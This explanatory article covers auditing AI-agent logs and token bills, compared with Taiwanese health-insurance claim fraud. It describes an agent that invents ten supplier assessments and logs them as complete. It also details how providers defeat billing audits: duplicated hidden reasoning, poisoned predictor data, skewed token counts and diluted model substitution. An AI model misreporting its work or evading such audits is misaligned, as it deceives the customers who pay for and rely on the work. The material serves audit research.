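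Secure hardware is the nearest equivalent of the card's chip. Some processors have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running there. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest putting the gateway inside such an area, so that an auditor can confirm that the gateway is the published version and that nobody has switched off its recording. They leave this for future work and warn that an attacker might steal the signing key or find a way around the protected area.

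According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), adapting this hardware to agents is a significant engineering challenge, partly because language models need so much memory. Protecting only the gateway should be easier, since it is a far smaller program than a model. The hardware also can't check whether the program it protects works correctly. As *AI Identity* (2026) points out, it will run whatever code it receives as written, which would include a recorder that skips every tenth purchase.

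In the remaining option, the service that the agent uses makes the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol for this called Sello. The manufacturer would give its agent a signed credential containing the manufacturer's public encryption key, which the agent shows when it orders a report. The seller carries out the order, writes a receipt, encrypts it so that only the manufacturer can read it, signs it and sends it to a transparency log. The manufacturer can later look up every receipt linked to that credential. Neither the agent nor its operator has the seller's signing key, so they can't forge or change a receipt.

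Each receipt is 467 bytes. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. The standard receipt has no price field, though a seller may add its own fields. It contains fingerprints of the request and response, so the manufacturer needs its own copies of the request and response to see what the agent bought.

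Receipts can be missing too. An agent that uses a service outside the scheme leaves no record in it. The transparency log might return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests that sellers send receipts to several logs, or that customers download a whole log and search it themselves. The seller might also work with the operator to issue false receipts.

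The table compares the four arrangements. The first three rows assume that nobody outside has a copy or an anchor of the log.

| Recorder | Who could still change entries unnoticed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own software | The operator, or anyone else who controls the software | Actions the software fails to log |
| Gateway | Whoever runs the gateway | Requests that take another route |
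| Gateway in secure hardware | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection | Requests that take another route |
| Receipts from the service | Nobody, once the receipt is in a public log | Services that issue no receipts |

Receipts would give the manufacturer the strongest protection against the agent's operator, but no service had adopted the design when Figuera published it in May 2026. Sellers have little reason to do the extra work unless customers or regulators demand it. Until sellers issue receipts, the manufacturer can run its own gateway and compare the gateway's log with the seller's bill.

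## False entries in a record that nobody has altered

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry, but not that the entry was true when it was made. Suppose a healthy man pays a clinic himself for the check-up he needs for a driving licence. The clinic puts his insurance card in the reader, records a stomach infection and bills the insurer for a consultation and medicine. The card was in the reader, the signature is valid, and the insurer's database keeps the entry exactly as the clinic sent it.

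Integrity, completeness and truth are separate properties of a log. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, completeness if none is missing, and truth if the events happened as described. The clinic's log is intact and complete, but it records a stomach infection the man never had. Better protection against tampering would only preserve the false diagnosis. The clinic can profit from the false entry because it writes the record and sends the bill.

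### How the insurer checks a claim

The insurer pays providers before it finishes checking their claims. The 2010 slides from the Bureau of National Health Insurance show a provisional payment after 15 or 30 days, adjusted for how much the insurer had deducted from the provider's earlier claims, and a final payment after 60 days.

The false entry for a stomach infection passes the automatic rules because an adult man can have one and the medicine suits it. It also passes the comparison with card uploads because the man handed over his card at the desk, so the false visit has a matching upload.

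Statistical profiles compare a provider's claims with those of similar providers. The insurer's database can break down claims by procedure, disease or patient. A false claim for an unusual procedure is easier to notice than one for a stomach infection, which looks like thousands of real claims. The National Health Insurance Administration's handbook on honest claims describes a dentist who treated patients for gum disease and billed for resetting dislocated jaws. He had claimed only a few thousand points when the insurer noticed, presumably because most dentists seldom see a dislocated jaw.

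In peer review, medical experts read sampled patient records and can judge whether the treatment suited the recorded illness. But the clinic wrote the record, and if it describes cramps, an infection and the usual medicine, the experts have no reason to object.

So a clinic that makes up diagnoses of common illnesses in moderate numbers can pass all four checks. To catch it, the insurer needs evidence recorded by someone other than the clinic.

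### Check-ups billed as illnesses

The man's case resembles two that the insurer publicised in November 2026. *自費減重、醫美也可能中招* (2026), from the news site 三立新聞網, reports that the insurer found that a clinic in Yilan County and another in New Taipei had made false claims for people who came for self-paid licence check-ups. The insurer suspended one clinic from May 2026 and the other from July, each for a year.

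The insurer searched for people who had an insured claim on the same day as a self-paid check-up. Clinics don't bill the insurer for these check-ups, so it presumably got the list of them elsewhere, perhaps from the licensing authorities. A patient can have a check-up and a real stomach ache on the same day, so the insurer's staff interviewed the patients one by one and penalised the clinics after confirming the violations.

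A year is a severe penalty, since most false claims bring a suspension of one to three months under the rules in the insurer's handbook. In serious cases the insurer ends a clinic's contract, and the clinic can't apply for a new one for a year. Claims for invented visits count as serious once they exceed 100,000 points. In a similar licence case that the National Health Insurance Administration described in 2022, the false claims came to just over 6,000 points and the suspension lasted one month.

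Clinics have used the same method with self-paid weight-loss and cosmetic treatment, and with vaccinations. Slides from the Bureau of National Health Insurance (2012) describe a children's clinic in Taichung that registered the mother's card when a newborn came for a vaccination, then billed for a consultation with the mother and for treating the baby's umbilical cord. The Bureau acknowledges that some clinics make such claims because they don't understand the rules.

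### A second swipe for an extra sequence number

A clinic can also get two sequence numbers from one visit. Suppose a woman sees a doctor on Monday and the clinic registers her card twice, producing the numbers 0012 and 0013. The clinic uses 0012 for the real visit. It then invents a visit on the Saturday before, reports that she forgot her card that day, and gives 0013 as the number issued when she brought the card in on Monday.

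The invented visit leaves no gap in the sequence, and the number 0013 did come from the woman's card. The number is two days late, but the rule for forgotten cards, which lets patients who did forget their cards get their money back, accounts for the delay. The simplest test is to ask the woman whether she was at the clinic on Saturday. An auditor could also count how often a clinic reports a forgotten card on a day when the same patient had an ordinary visit.

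The handbook describes a doctor who obtained more than NT$31.9 million with second swipes and invented visits. He also billed for long-term prescriptions he had not written and home visits he had not made, which brought the total to about NT$48 million. The fraud lasted 11 years and 7 months. The handbook disguises the people in its cases but bases the cases on court judgments. This one suggests that the insurer's routine checks can miss even large frauds for years.

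Some clinics bill for false visits without using the card. The National Health Insurance Administration's *診所自創就醫紀錄，以G000異常代碼虛報醫療費用* describes a clinic that bought personal data online and used an exception code to bill for visits by people whose cards it had never held. The clinic also registered the cards of people who came for free check-ups when it opened. One of them noticed the false visits and reported the clinic, and the insurer ended the clinic's contract.

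### Goods exchanged for swipes

A patient has little reason to protect a clinic that invents an illness for him unless the clinic gives him something in return. Some clinics register a patient's card, give him pain patches, massage oil or supplements such as ginkgo and lutein, and bill the insurer for treating an illness. Some also keep the card.

The insurer can't rely on these patients to complain, but the card records of a group of them can show a pattern. In one case, the National Health Insurance Administration noticed that many households had several members who often registered their cards at a clinic on the same day. Its staff then visited and found that people had been using their own and their relatives' cards to get patches and joint supplements.

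Patients may also admit their part when asked. In the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *衛部爭字第1143403528號審定*, 12 people told the insurer that they had used relatives' cards to collect medicine or ginkgo, or had come only for a vaccination. The insurer linked their statements to 321 claims for 22 people, worth 143,938 points, and ended the clinic's contract.

The remaining two patterns on the November list are rented pharmacists' licences and false fees for doctors' home visits. The National Health Insurance Administration found one rented licence because the pharmacist was studying at a university far from the pharmacy that billed in his name. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *衛部爭字第1123405553號審定* concerns a home-visit case in which the insurer learned from a patient's son and another carer that the patient saw the doctor once a month. The clinic had billed 104,051 points for 67 additional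 home visits over more than two years.

### Allegations against a clinic in New Taipei

In June 2026, police in New Taipei accused a doctor of billing the insurer for treatment that patients had already paid for. *涉偽造3千件AB版病歷詐健保費475萬* (張, 2026) reports that the allegations cover more than 3,000 records and about NT$4.75 million. The doctor denies all the allegations. The police have referred the case to prosecutors on suspicion of fraud and forgery.

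According to the police, the clinic charged patients for endoscopies, tests for a stomach bacterium, haemorrhoid surgery and some medicines. Before sending its monthly data to the insurer, it allegedly rewrote the records to show the same treatments as insured. The police also suspect it of billing for medicine that patients never received.

If the allegations are true, each treatment had two records, and the insurer received the false one. A fingerprint of the original, deposited with someone else on the day of the treatment, would have exposed the rewriting, but a fingerprint of the monthly data would only have shown that the false version hadn't changed since the fingerprint was taken. When the police searched the clinic in December 2025, they seized patients' consent forms for self-paid treatment, along with suppliers' quotations and delivery notes. Such papers can be useful evidence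 because the patient or the supplier also helped create them and may still have a copy.

### What patients can check in My Health Bank

Patients can see their records in My Health Bank, a part of the insurer's phone app. For each visit, it shows the diagnosis, the names of the treatments and the points the provider claimed, and patients can report an error through the app. The insurer says people have downloaded the app more than 15 million times.

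Patients have found many false claims this way. In 2020 and the first eleven months of 2021, nearly 40 percent of reports of suspected violations to the insurer came from people who had looked at My Health Bank. One report can lead the insurer to many other false entries. The National Health Insurance Administration describes a patient who had paid for a smear test and then found a record of a visit for an illness. When the insurer interviewed other patients of the same clinic, it found that the clinic had invented menstrual disorders for dozens of women who had paid for abortions themselves. The false claims exceeded 100,000 points, and the insurer ended the clinic's contract.

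The app helps only if patients check their records, and a download doesn't show that they did. Patients also spot some errors more easily than others. Most know whether they went to a clinic on Saturday, but fewer can tell whether a blood sample was tested for six substances or eight. Someone who accepted free ginkgo in exchange for a swipe of their card may see the false entry and not report it.

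Some doctors have responded by asking patients to sign a slip that confirms the treatment. Prosecutors said at the insurer's seminars that such a slip has some value as evidence but is not conclusive, and that they would still compare the claim with what the doctor actually did.

### Doctors' objections to deductions and penalties

Clinics object that patients can be wrong too. In the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *衛部爭字第1143406037號審定*, seven patients told the insurer that they had seen only one doctor on a given day, or had seen two but had no need for the second. The clinic had billed for both visits. The false claims came to NT$2,485, and the insurer suspended the clinic for a month. The clinic appealed, arguing that the statements were false and one-sided and that the penalty was disproportionate. The ministry rejected the appeal.

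The objection has some force, because the insurer interviewed these patients two to seven months after their visits. Seven similar accounts are more convincing than one, but their details can still be wrong. In the case covered by the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *衛部爭字第1153400022號審定*, the insurer interviewed 15 patients whose clinic had billed for acupuncture. Some said they had never received it, and others said they had received it at only some visits. The insurer first recorded that one patient had acupuncture at half of the visits, but later corrected this to all but one or two. It still suspended the clinic for three months.

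Other disputes concern what counts as a false claim. In the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *衛部爭字第1123405521號審定*, a clinic had billed for patients who came in for routine chronic disease tests. The insurer considered the claims false because no doctor had seen the patients, and fined the clinic's doctor NT$40,636, twice the amount claimed. The doctor argued that the insurer was playing with words, since a chronic disease is a disease. The ministry rejected this appeal as well. The two sides may have agreed on what happened and disagreed only about the billing rule.

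Deductions based on samples can also penalize honest providers. Suppose experts would reject 3 percent of a clinic's claims if they read them all, but they read only 100, chosen at random. The chance that they reject five or more is 18 percent, and in that case the clinic loses at least 5 percent of its payment for the whole set. Over several years the errors should roughly cancel out, but a small clinic may notice the loss in a bad month.

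In an article for doctors, the National Health Insurance Administration defends its investigations by arguing that false claims reduce what honest providers are paid, and that no budget increase would be enough if such claims became widespread. This follows from the capped budget and is a good reason to pursue invented visits, but it doesn't address the objection from doctors that the insurer rejects treatment they consider necessary. The rules allow for honest mistakes, since a clinic can avoid the penalties by reporting a wrong claim and repaying the money before any inspection.

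Po-Chang Lee, who used to work at the insurer, accepts both arguments. In *911 Cases of NHI Fraud in a Decade*, he opposes heavy use of deductions because only professionals can judge whether a treatment was necessary. He would prefer a specialist team to search the claims data for suspicious patterns and networks. He also criticises a 2023 change that made NT$100,000 an important threshold for referring some suspected frauds to prosecutors. He worries that a dishonest clinic may treat penalties below that threshold as a cost of doing business.

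The insurer's scale of fines shows how this could happen. If a clinic falsely claims an amount G, the insurer detects it with probability p, and the fine is k times the claim on top of repayment, then:

expected gain = (1 − p) × G − p × k × G

This is positive whenever p is below 1 ÷ (k + 1). For false claims of up to 25,000 points, the fine is twice the amount, so cheating pays on average if the chance of detection is below one in three. In serious cases the fine is fifteen times the amount, and the threshold falls to one in sixteen. The formula leaves out prison and suspension, which can matter more than the fine, as suspension surely did for the clinic that lost a month of insured work over NT$2,485.

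### Confirming what an agent reports

An entry in an agent's log likewise deserves more weight when a party with a different interest confirms it.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent reports that it has assessed all 51 suppliers. For ten of them, the seller charged for the report but the download failed, and the model wrote an assessment from general knowledge. The log contains 51 finished assessments, and nobody has altered it. The seller's bill lists 51 reports, which confirms that the agent bought them but not that it read them. It wouldn't help much for the agent's operator to have a second agent approve the work, because the operator is paid when the task is finished.

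The manufacturer has a different interest, since it will rely on the assessments. One of its employees could pick five assessments at random and compare them with the reports. If ten of the 51 assessments were false, this would find at least one of them 68 percent of the time, and checking ten assessments would raise the figure to 91 percent. The operator must not know in advance which ones the employee will pick. For some tasks the manufacturer can check everything. If it had ordered a program, for example, it could run its own tests instead of trusting an "all tests passed" entry in the log.

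A seller also has a reason to exaggerate its deliveries, because it gets paid for them. Suppose it signs a receipt that includes the fingerprint of a report on Orme Castings. If the manufacturer has a file with the same fingerprint, it received that file. If it has no such file, the seller may have sent nothing, or the agent may have lost the report.

The manufacturer isn't neutral either, because it saves $2 by denying that the report arrived. Its word is more convincing when it confirms a delivery it must pay for than when it denies one. A patient usually gains nothing by denying that he had acupuncture, so his denial is better evidence than the manufacturer's. Both can confirm only what they can observe. The manufacturer can tell that a 14-page report arrived, but probably not whether its sales figures are correct.

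Confirmation fails when the two parties have agreed to share the proceeds. One court case in the insurer's handbook involves a dentist who worked at a hospital and secretly ran his own clinic. The hospital and the clinic bought false teeth from the same laboratory, which overcharged the hospital and used the extra money to reduce the clinic's bills. The hospital might have expected its dentist to notice the inflated prices, but he was profiting from them.

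An agent's operator and a seller could make the same arrangement. The seller would charge the manufacturer $3 for a $2 report and secretly pass 50 cents to the operator. The agent's log, the seller's signed receipt and the invoice would all show $3. A third signature would add no protection if the signer also got a share.

The manufacturer then needs evidence from outside the arrangement. It could order a few reports itself, under a name the seller doesn't know, and compare the prices. It could also compare its agent's purchases with those of other customers, as the insurer did when it compared households. An employee of the seller might also tell it about the payments.

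## Overcharging for AI work: what a log can show

The simplest way to overcharge for AI work is to use the wrong price, such as $3 for a $2 report. A seller can also overstate the quantity, bill for work that nobody did, charge for a more expensive model than the one that ran, or include work the customer didn't need. The table shows which log entry would expose each kind of overcharge and who should write it.

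| Overcharge | Example | Entry that would expose it | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price | $3 for a $2 report | Agreed price and date of the price list | The seller signs it and the customer keeps a copy |
| Inflated quantity | 12,000 tokens billed, 8,000 generated | Count of units supplied | For orders, the customer's own gateway; for tokens, a meter the seller can't change |
| Work never done | A search that never ran | The result and its fingerprint | The outside service that ran it, or the customer who received it |
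| Cheaper model sold as a dearer one | A small model answers, at the large model's price | Identity of the model that ran | Secure hardware, or an auditor with access to the seller's system |
| Needless work | The same report bought twice | The earlier result, its version and the reason for the repeat | A recorder that the agent can't change |

Unlike most other forms of overcharging, needless work can be billed accurately. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, describe a system for checking token bills and acknowledge that a correctly billed job may still contain redundant calls. The customer has to take a complaint about those calls to whoever ran the agent.

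### Prices and models at ten resellers

A token bill usually has at least three prices. The provider charges one price for text the model reads, a lower one for text it has recently processed and can reuse from its cache, and a higher one for text the model writes:

cost = (tokens read − cached tokens) × reading price + cached tokens × cached price + tokens written × writing price

Suppose a model call reads 6,200 tokens, 5,000 of them from the cache, and writes 140. At invented prices of $5, $0.50 and $25 per million tokens for uncached input, cached input and output, the call should cost 1.2 cents. If the provider ignores the cache discount, it charges 3.45 cents, nearly three times as much. A customer whose log contains the three counts and the price list can find this error with a spreadsheet.

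*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for ten companies that resell access to other developers' models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, eight charged exactly what their published prices implied, and the other two charged 7.6 percent and 62.8 percent more.

The comparison used each reseller's own token counts, so it could reveal a wrong price but not a false count. One of the eight resellers with a correct bill reported about 365,000 output tokens for the test questions, while OpenAI's own service reported 201,000. The reseller may have overstated the count, or its model may have given longer answers.

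The researchers also tested whether customers got the model they had paid for. They trained classifiers to recognise 24 models by features such as the number of reasoning steps, correctness and formatting. The classifier recognised GPT-5 in 97 percent of responses when they requested it from OpenAI's own service, but in only 48, 35 and 13 percent when they requested it from three resellers. Those resellers may have substituted another model, although hidden instructions or shortened responses could also have confused the classifier.

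A log entry with the name "GPT-5" wouldn't prove that GPT-5 produced the response, because the agent's software normally copies the name from the reseller's response. Testing the responses to identify the model is better, but a reseller can make this harder by replacing the model in only a fraction of requests, a tactic that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. The same paper cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass such tests.

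### Why the customer can't count hidden reasoning

Providers charge for the tokens in a model's reasoning but often show the customer only a summary, or nothing. They withhold the full reasoning to protect their intellectual property and to keep attackers from using it to get around safety measures.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured four OpenAI reasoning models and found between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every token of the answer. At the lower ratio, a customer who receives a 300-token answer also pays for about 7,500 tokens of reasoning, but can check only the 300. If the provider bills for 10,000 hidden tokens instead, the answer is the same, so *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a false token count as leaving no signal in the output.

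Estimating the hidden part doesn't work well either. Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the amount of reasoning from the lengths of the question and answer. On four sets of tasks, its prediction came within 25 percent of the true figure only 20 to 29 percent of the time. A better predictor would help, but the same model can reason for longer on one run than on the next, so accurate bills for the same question can differ.

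### Token inflation and call inflation

Sun and colleagues use "token inflation" to mean an increase in hidden tokens that raises the bill without necessarily improving the answer. A provider can report a false token count, or it can make the model produce real but useless text, for example by secretly telling it to think in as many steps as possible. An accurate meter would expose the false count but not the useless text.

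"Call inflation" is the equivalent for an agent's actions. The company that runs the agent may bill for calls that never happened, or split a simple task into many small ones. It may also run irrelevant searches, or have several agents send each other long messages. Our manufacturer can check purchases against the seller's records, but if the agent runs entirely on the operator's computers, no outsider can confirm that calls between the operator's own models took place.

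These overcharges multiply when a provider combines them. Suppose it generates 8,000 tokens with a model that costs $5 per million tokens, but bills for 12,000 tokens from a better model that costs $25 per million. The customer pays 30 cents for 4 cents' worth of work. The false count raises the bill by a factor of 1.5 and the model substitution raises it by a factor of 5, for a combined factor of 7.5.

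### A test with a guarantee

Even a customer who can see all the text can't be sure how many tokens the model generated, because the same word can be split in different ways. A model may write "Morocco" as one token or as three ("Mor", "oc" and "co"). *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for detecting a provider that exploits this to overcharge.

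An independent auditor sends the provider a question and gets back some text and a token count. The auditor has access to the model's probabilities for each next token, and uses them to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. The difference between the reported and estimated counts, E, updates a running score that starts at 1:

new score = old score × (1 + w × E)

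The weight w controls how strongly the score reacts. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score does not tend to rise. The auditor accuses the provider when the score passes 20, and an honest provider has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching that level.

For a small Llama model, the researchers used a weight of 0.07. If the provider adds two tokens to every answer, the score grows by about 14 percent with each answer and passes 20 after 23 answers, ignoring random variation. In experiments on simulated providers running small open models, the test detected the dishonest ones after fewer than about 70 answers and produced no false positives in 450 audits of honest ones.

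Artola Velasco and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the test will eventually detect any provider that overstates its counts on average, whatever method it uses.

### How a provider could pass the audits

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked this test and two others that deal with hidden reasoning, acting as a provider that knows how the audit works.

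| Audit | What the auditor checks | Inflation that passed |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether samples of the hidden reasoning fit the answer | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Whether the count is close to a predicted one | 247% |
| Artola Velasco and colleagues | Whether the counts for visible text are too high overall | 51% |

In CoIn, the provider divides its hidden reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and commits to them with a Merkle tree. The auditor then checks whether sampled blocks are similar in meaning to the answer. Hoque and colleagues added copies of the real reasoning, which fit the answer as well as the original did. On average, this would raise an honest $100 bill for reasoning to $1,569. When they changed a few tokens in each copy, so that a check for identical blocks would miss them, they could still add 687 percent to the bill. The Merkle tree doesn't reveal the copies because the provider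 adds them before committing to the blocks.

PALACE predicts how long the reasoning was from the question and answer, using a model trained on examples from the provider. Hoque and colleagues planted false examples in that training data. Afterwards, starting an answer with "Think harder" raised the prediction by 247 percent on average. An auditor could prevent this by using independent training data, but the provider would still write the answers, and rewriting them to be longer raised the prediction by 30 percent even without planted data.

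A provider can pass the third audit by understating most token counts slightly and overstating a few by a lot. With an illustrative weight of 0.01, understating nine answers by 41 tokens each multiplies the score by 0.59 each time, so it falls from 1 to about 0.009. Overstating the tenth answer by 10,000 tokens then multiplies the score by 101, which raises it to 0.87. The provider has billed 9,631 tokens too many, but its score is lower than when it started. Over 1,000 answers, this pattern raised the bill by 50.85 percent without detection.

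This is consistent with the proof. With a fixed weight, the guarantee requires the average overcharge to be large compared with its variation from one answer to the next, and an occasional jump of 10,000 tokens breaks that condition. A version of the test whose weight shrinks over time doesn't need this condition, but its guarantee assumes that the provider never changes its method. Both versions also need an unbiased estimate of the honest count. Hoque and colleagues found that the estimates ran too high on ordinary reasoning text, which gave the provider more room to cheat.

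The 51 percent figure probably overstates the danger for visible text. The paper's numbers imply an average answer of about 1,900 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 characters of English. A token normally covers at least one character, so an answer of that length can't contain 11,900 tokens, and anyone who checked a claim that high against the answer would notice. Adding 1,000 tokens to every tenth answer would be harder to rule out, but by the same arithmetic it would raise the bill by only about 4 percent.

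Customers can't make this check on hidden reasoning, so the 1,469 percent result is more worrying. CoIn and PALACE both rely on material from the provider, which has the strongest reason to falsify it. The guarantee from Artola Velasco and colleagues requires visible text and an auditor with access to the model. Customers of commercial reasoning models usually have neither.

### Seven of fifteen services

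A provider can also overcharge while reporting every token correctly, by making the model's answers longer than necessary. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this on four open models. One was a hidden instruction to validate the answer from multiple perspectives. Every method made answers at least ten times longer on average, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

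They then looked for signs of this in real services by asking each of 20 questions twice, once normally and once with a request to set out the steps. The second answer should normally be much longer, but a service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them. A question scores two points if the second answer is no longer than the first, one point if it is up to 60 percent longer, and zero otherwise. The test flags a service if its three highest scores add up to three or more.

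Seven of 15 services that sold access to OpenAI models scored at least three out of six, the minimum for a flag. Six of them scored exactly three and one scored four. Three questions on which the answer grew by less than 60 percent were enough to flag a service. Chen and colleagues call the seven services' behaviour "consistent with" inflation but say the result doesn't prove that any provider did it deliberately.

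All seven flagged services advertised models from the GPT-5 series, while the four that offered the older GPT-4o-mini all scored zero. The researchers had set the threshold using open models from other developers. GPT-5 models may respond less to a request for visible steps, especially if the reported count includes hidden reasoning. But of two services that advertised the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, one scored zero and the other scored three, so the model alone may not explain the flags. Running the test many times on OpenAI's own service would show how often an unmodified model gets flagged.

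A customer could reasonably respond to a flag by testing the service again or trying a competitor. The flag wouldn't justify withholding payment, because the customer did receive the tokens on the bill.

### Hardware, proofs, reruns and prices per result

Secure hardware could count tokens in a protected area that the provider can't alter, then sign the total. According to Hoque and colleagues, this would settle disputes over how to divide visible text into tokens. For hidden reasoning, the model itself would also have to run inside the protected area, because otherwise the provider could feed the counter copied text and get a valid receipt. Sun and colleagues put the loss of speed from modern secure hardware at under 3 percent in some cases, but the provider would need suitable machines and the customer would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

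A cryptographic proof can show that a calculation followed agreed rules without revealing the private data in it. In Du and colleagues' scheme, the provider commits to its records before it knows which requests the auditor will choose, then produces proofs only for those requests. In a test with eight model calls, this reduced the delay during the job from 1.2 seconds to less than a hundredth of a second. But the proofs they timed covered the billing arithmetic and some links between records, not the model's computation. These proofs could show that 12,000 tokens at the agreed price cost 30 cents, but not that the model generated 12,000 tokens.

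A third party with a copy of the model could also rerun a sample of requests. If a provider inflated one request in ten, a random sample of 30 would include at least one inflated request 96 percent of the time. The auditor would need the provider's record of the random choices the model made, because without it, even an honestly billed request could produce output of a different length when rerun. The auditor would see the customer's data and the provider's model, so the customer and the provider would both have to trust the auditor. A rerun with the same hidden instruction would reproduce the padding, so the auditor would have to examine the instructions too.

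Customers who pay for results don't have to count tokens. Sun and colleagues list a research service from the company Firecrawl that in 2025 charged $9 for 1,000 credits and used one credit for each web page it analysed. A customer can count pages more easily than hidden tokens, although the service could still analyse pages that nobody needed. Under a price per finished task, the customer wouldn't pay for such waste. If the manufacturer paid its agent's operator $4 for each supplier assessment, with the reports included, 51 assessments would cost $204 whether the agent bought 51 reports or 60, and the operator would pay for the extra nine.

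But the operator would also keep any money it saved by using a cheaper model or skipping the reports, so the manufacturer would have to check the quality of the assessments more carefully. That is practical for a short assessment of a supplier but much harder for open-ended research, where a spending limit at least caps the loss.

### Signed purchase authorisations

Customers also need a record of what they agreed to buy. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, argues that today's payment systems assume a person is present at the checkout and offer little verifiable evidence of what the user intended. In April 2026 the alliance announced that it would develop standards for payments by agents, as reported in PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). It is starting from technical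 contributions by Mastercard and Google, whose contribution is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller first signs a description of the basket. The user then signs a "checkout mandate" that contains the basket's fingerprint and a "payment mandate" that ties the payment to the same basket. The seller and the payment company reply with signed receipts.

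When the user isn't present, they sign limits in advance and the agent signs the final purchase. For example, the manufacturer might authorise one standard report on a listed supplier for at most $2. The seller has to check the basket against these limits and reject it if the price is $3. The protocol currently allows only one successful purchase per advance authorisation, so the manufacturer would need to sign one for each order or have the agent buy the reports in a single basket.

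These documents are good evidence of the price and contents of an order. They are less suitable for token bills, because nobody knows at checkout how many tokens a task will take. The receipt shows that the seller accepted the order but not that the report arrived. AP2 doesn't specify how long each party must keep the documents or how a dispute would proceed, so the manufacturer should store its own copies.

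### Sixty-four reports on the invoice

The seller's invoice for the 51 suppliers lists 64 reports at $2 each, or $128. The agent's log contains 60 orders, for $120.

The manufacturer should compare the invoice with the log line by line, even when both list the same number of reports. Suppose the agent bought one premium report for $6 and the rest for $2 each. If the seller billed the premium report twice and left out a $2 report, the count would still match and every line would refer to a real purchase, but the bill would be $4 too high.

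Du and colleagues tested this kind of fraud on token bills. An auditor that only checked the signature on each record accepted the first false bill in all 100 trials. Two auditors that matched each accepted call to exactly one receipt rejected all 1,600 false bills. One of them didn't use proofs of the provider's metering, so the matching seems to have been enough in this test. The matching failed when the agent's software and the intermediary worked together to hide a call, because no independent record of that call reached the auditor.

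In the manufacturer's case, 60 lines on the invoice have correct prices and request identifiers that match orders in the log. The other four have identifiers that aren't in the log.

| Reports on the invoice | Number | Amount | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase of a report | 51 | $102 | Pays |
| Repeat, new version | 3 | $6 | Pays |
| Repeat, same version | 6 | $12 | Pays the seller and raises it with the operator |
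| No matching order in the log | 4 | $8 | Disputes it with the seller |
| Total | 64 | $128 | |

The manufacturer pays $120 and asks the seller for evidence of the other four orders. If the seller can't produce signed authorisations or any other evidence that the agent placed them, the seller should drop the $8 charge. If the seller produces four valid authorisations, the agent probably placed the orders and the log missed them. The manufacturer would then owe the $8, provided the reports arrived, and would have to ask the operator why the log was incomplete.

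The seller did nothing wrong over the $12. It delivered six reports that the agent ordered, and it couldn't tell that two were retries because the agent sent no idempotency key. The operator's contract determines whether it has to refund the money. If the contract required the agent to search its log before each purchase, the log will show that it didn't do this before the other four. The operator may also have charged for the tokens the agent used to read the six reports again. At 6,200 tokens per report and $5 per million tokens, that is about 19 cents, plus the cost of any hidden reasoning, which the manufacturer can't count.

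## Who holds the log, and who reads it

To get back the money for the repeat orders, the manufacturer has to show that the agent bought reports without first searching its log. If the operator has the only copy of that log, the manufacturer has to ask the operator, its opponent in the dispute, for the evidence.

Taiwan's health insurance system divides the handling of patient records among several parties. The patient carries the card, the clinic writes the entries, and the insurer keeps the database. Doctors read the entries before treating the patient, the insurer's staff read them to check claims, and patients can read their own in My Health Bank. The clinic can't choose who reads its entries, including any false ones.

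A patient can lock the chip on his card with a PIN, but he can't change the record it holds or read it at home. Still, a clinic normally needs the card to record a visit, so an entry is some evidence that the patient was there. An agent's credential provides no such evidence, because the operator can present it at any hour, or to many services at once, without the manufacturer knowing.

### Six possible holders

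Surapani and colleagues describe a chain of authority that runs from the human user through the operator, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tool. They want the user to be able to contest an action afterwards. The chain does not list the payer separately, because it deals with permission. In our example, the user is the employee who gave the agent the list of suppliers, and the payer is the manufacturer.

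| Holder of the log | Reason to alter or withhold entries | Payer's access in a dispute | Privacy exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Hiding a failed step, or serving the operator that controls it | None after the agent shuts down, unless a copy exists | Services it deals with may read the log |
| User | Hiding a careless approval | Easy while the user still works there | Small |
| Operator | Protecting its fees | Only with the operator's help | One company sees many customers' work |
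| Model provider | Protecting its token revenue | Difficult, as the payer may have no contract with it | One company sees the work of many operators' customers |
| Payer | Denying that something arrived | Immediate | The employer sees what its staff did, and perhaps the operator's methods |
| Neutral third party | Little, unless one side pays its fees | Under rules agreed in advance | One more company has a copy |

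The model provider's log would also be incomplete. If the software around the model never passes a report back to it, the provider can't tell whether the report arrived.

A company that buys as much agent work as the manufacturer does should probably keep the log itself. It can read the entries without asking anyone, and it earns nothing from extra actions. It may be tempted to delete the entry for a report it doesn't want to pay for, but the operator can guard against that by keeping a signed fingerprint of each batch. The employees have more to lose, since their employer would see in the log that one of them approved 30 purchases in a minute. A household that uses an agent to book holidays is unlikely to run its own log server, so it would need a third party, perhaps its bank, to keep the log.

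### Splitting the log

The parties could also divide the log. The operator would keep the full entries in encrypted form. The manufacturer would receive the price, quantity and request identifier of each purchase as it happens, along with the fingerprints. The seller would keep its own record of orders. No party could then change a price without contradicting another party's copy, although two of them could still agree on a false price.

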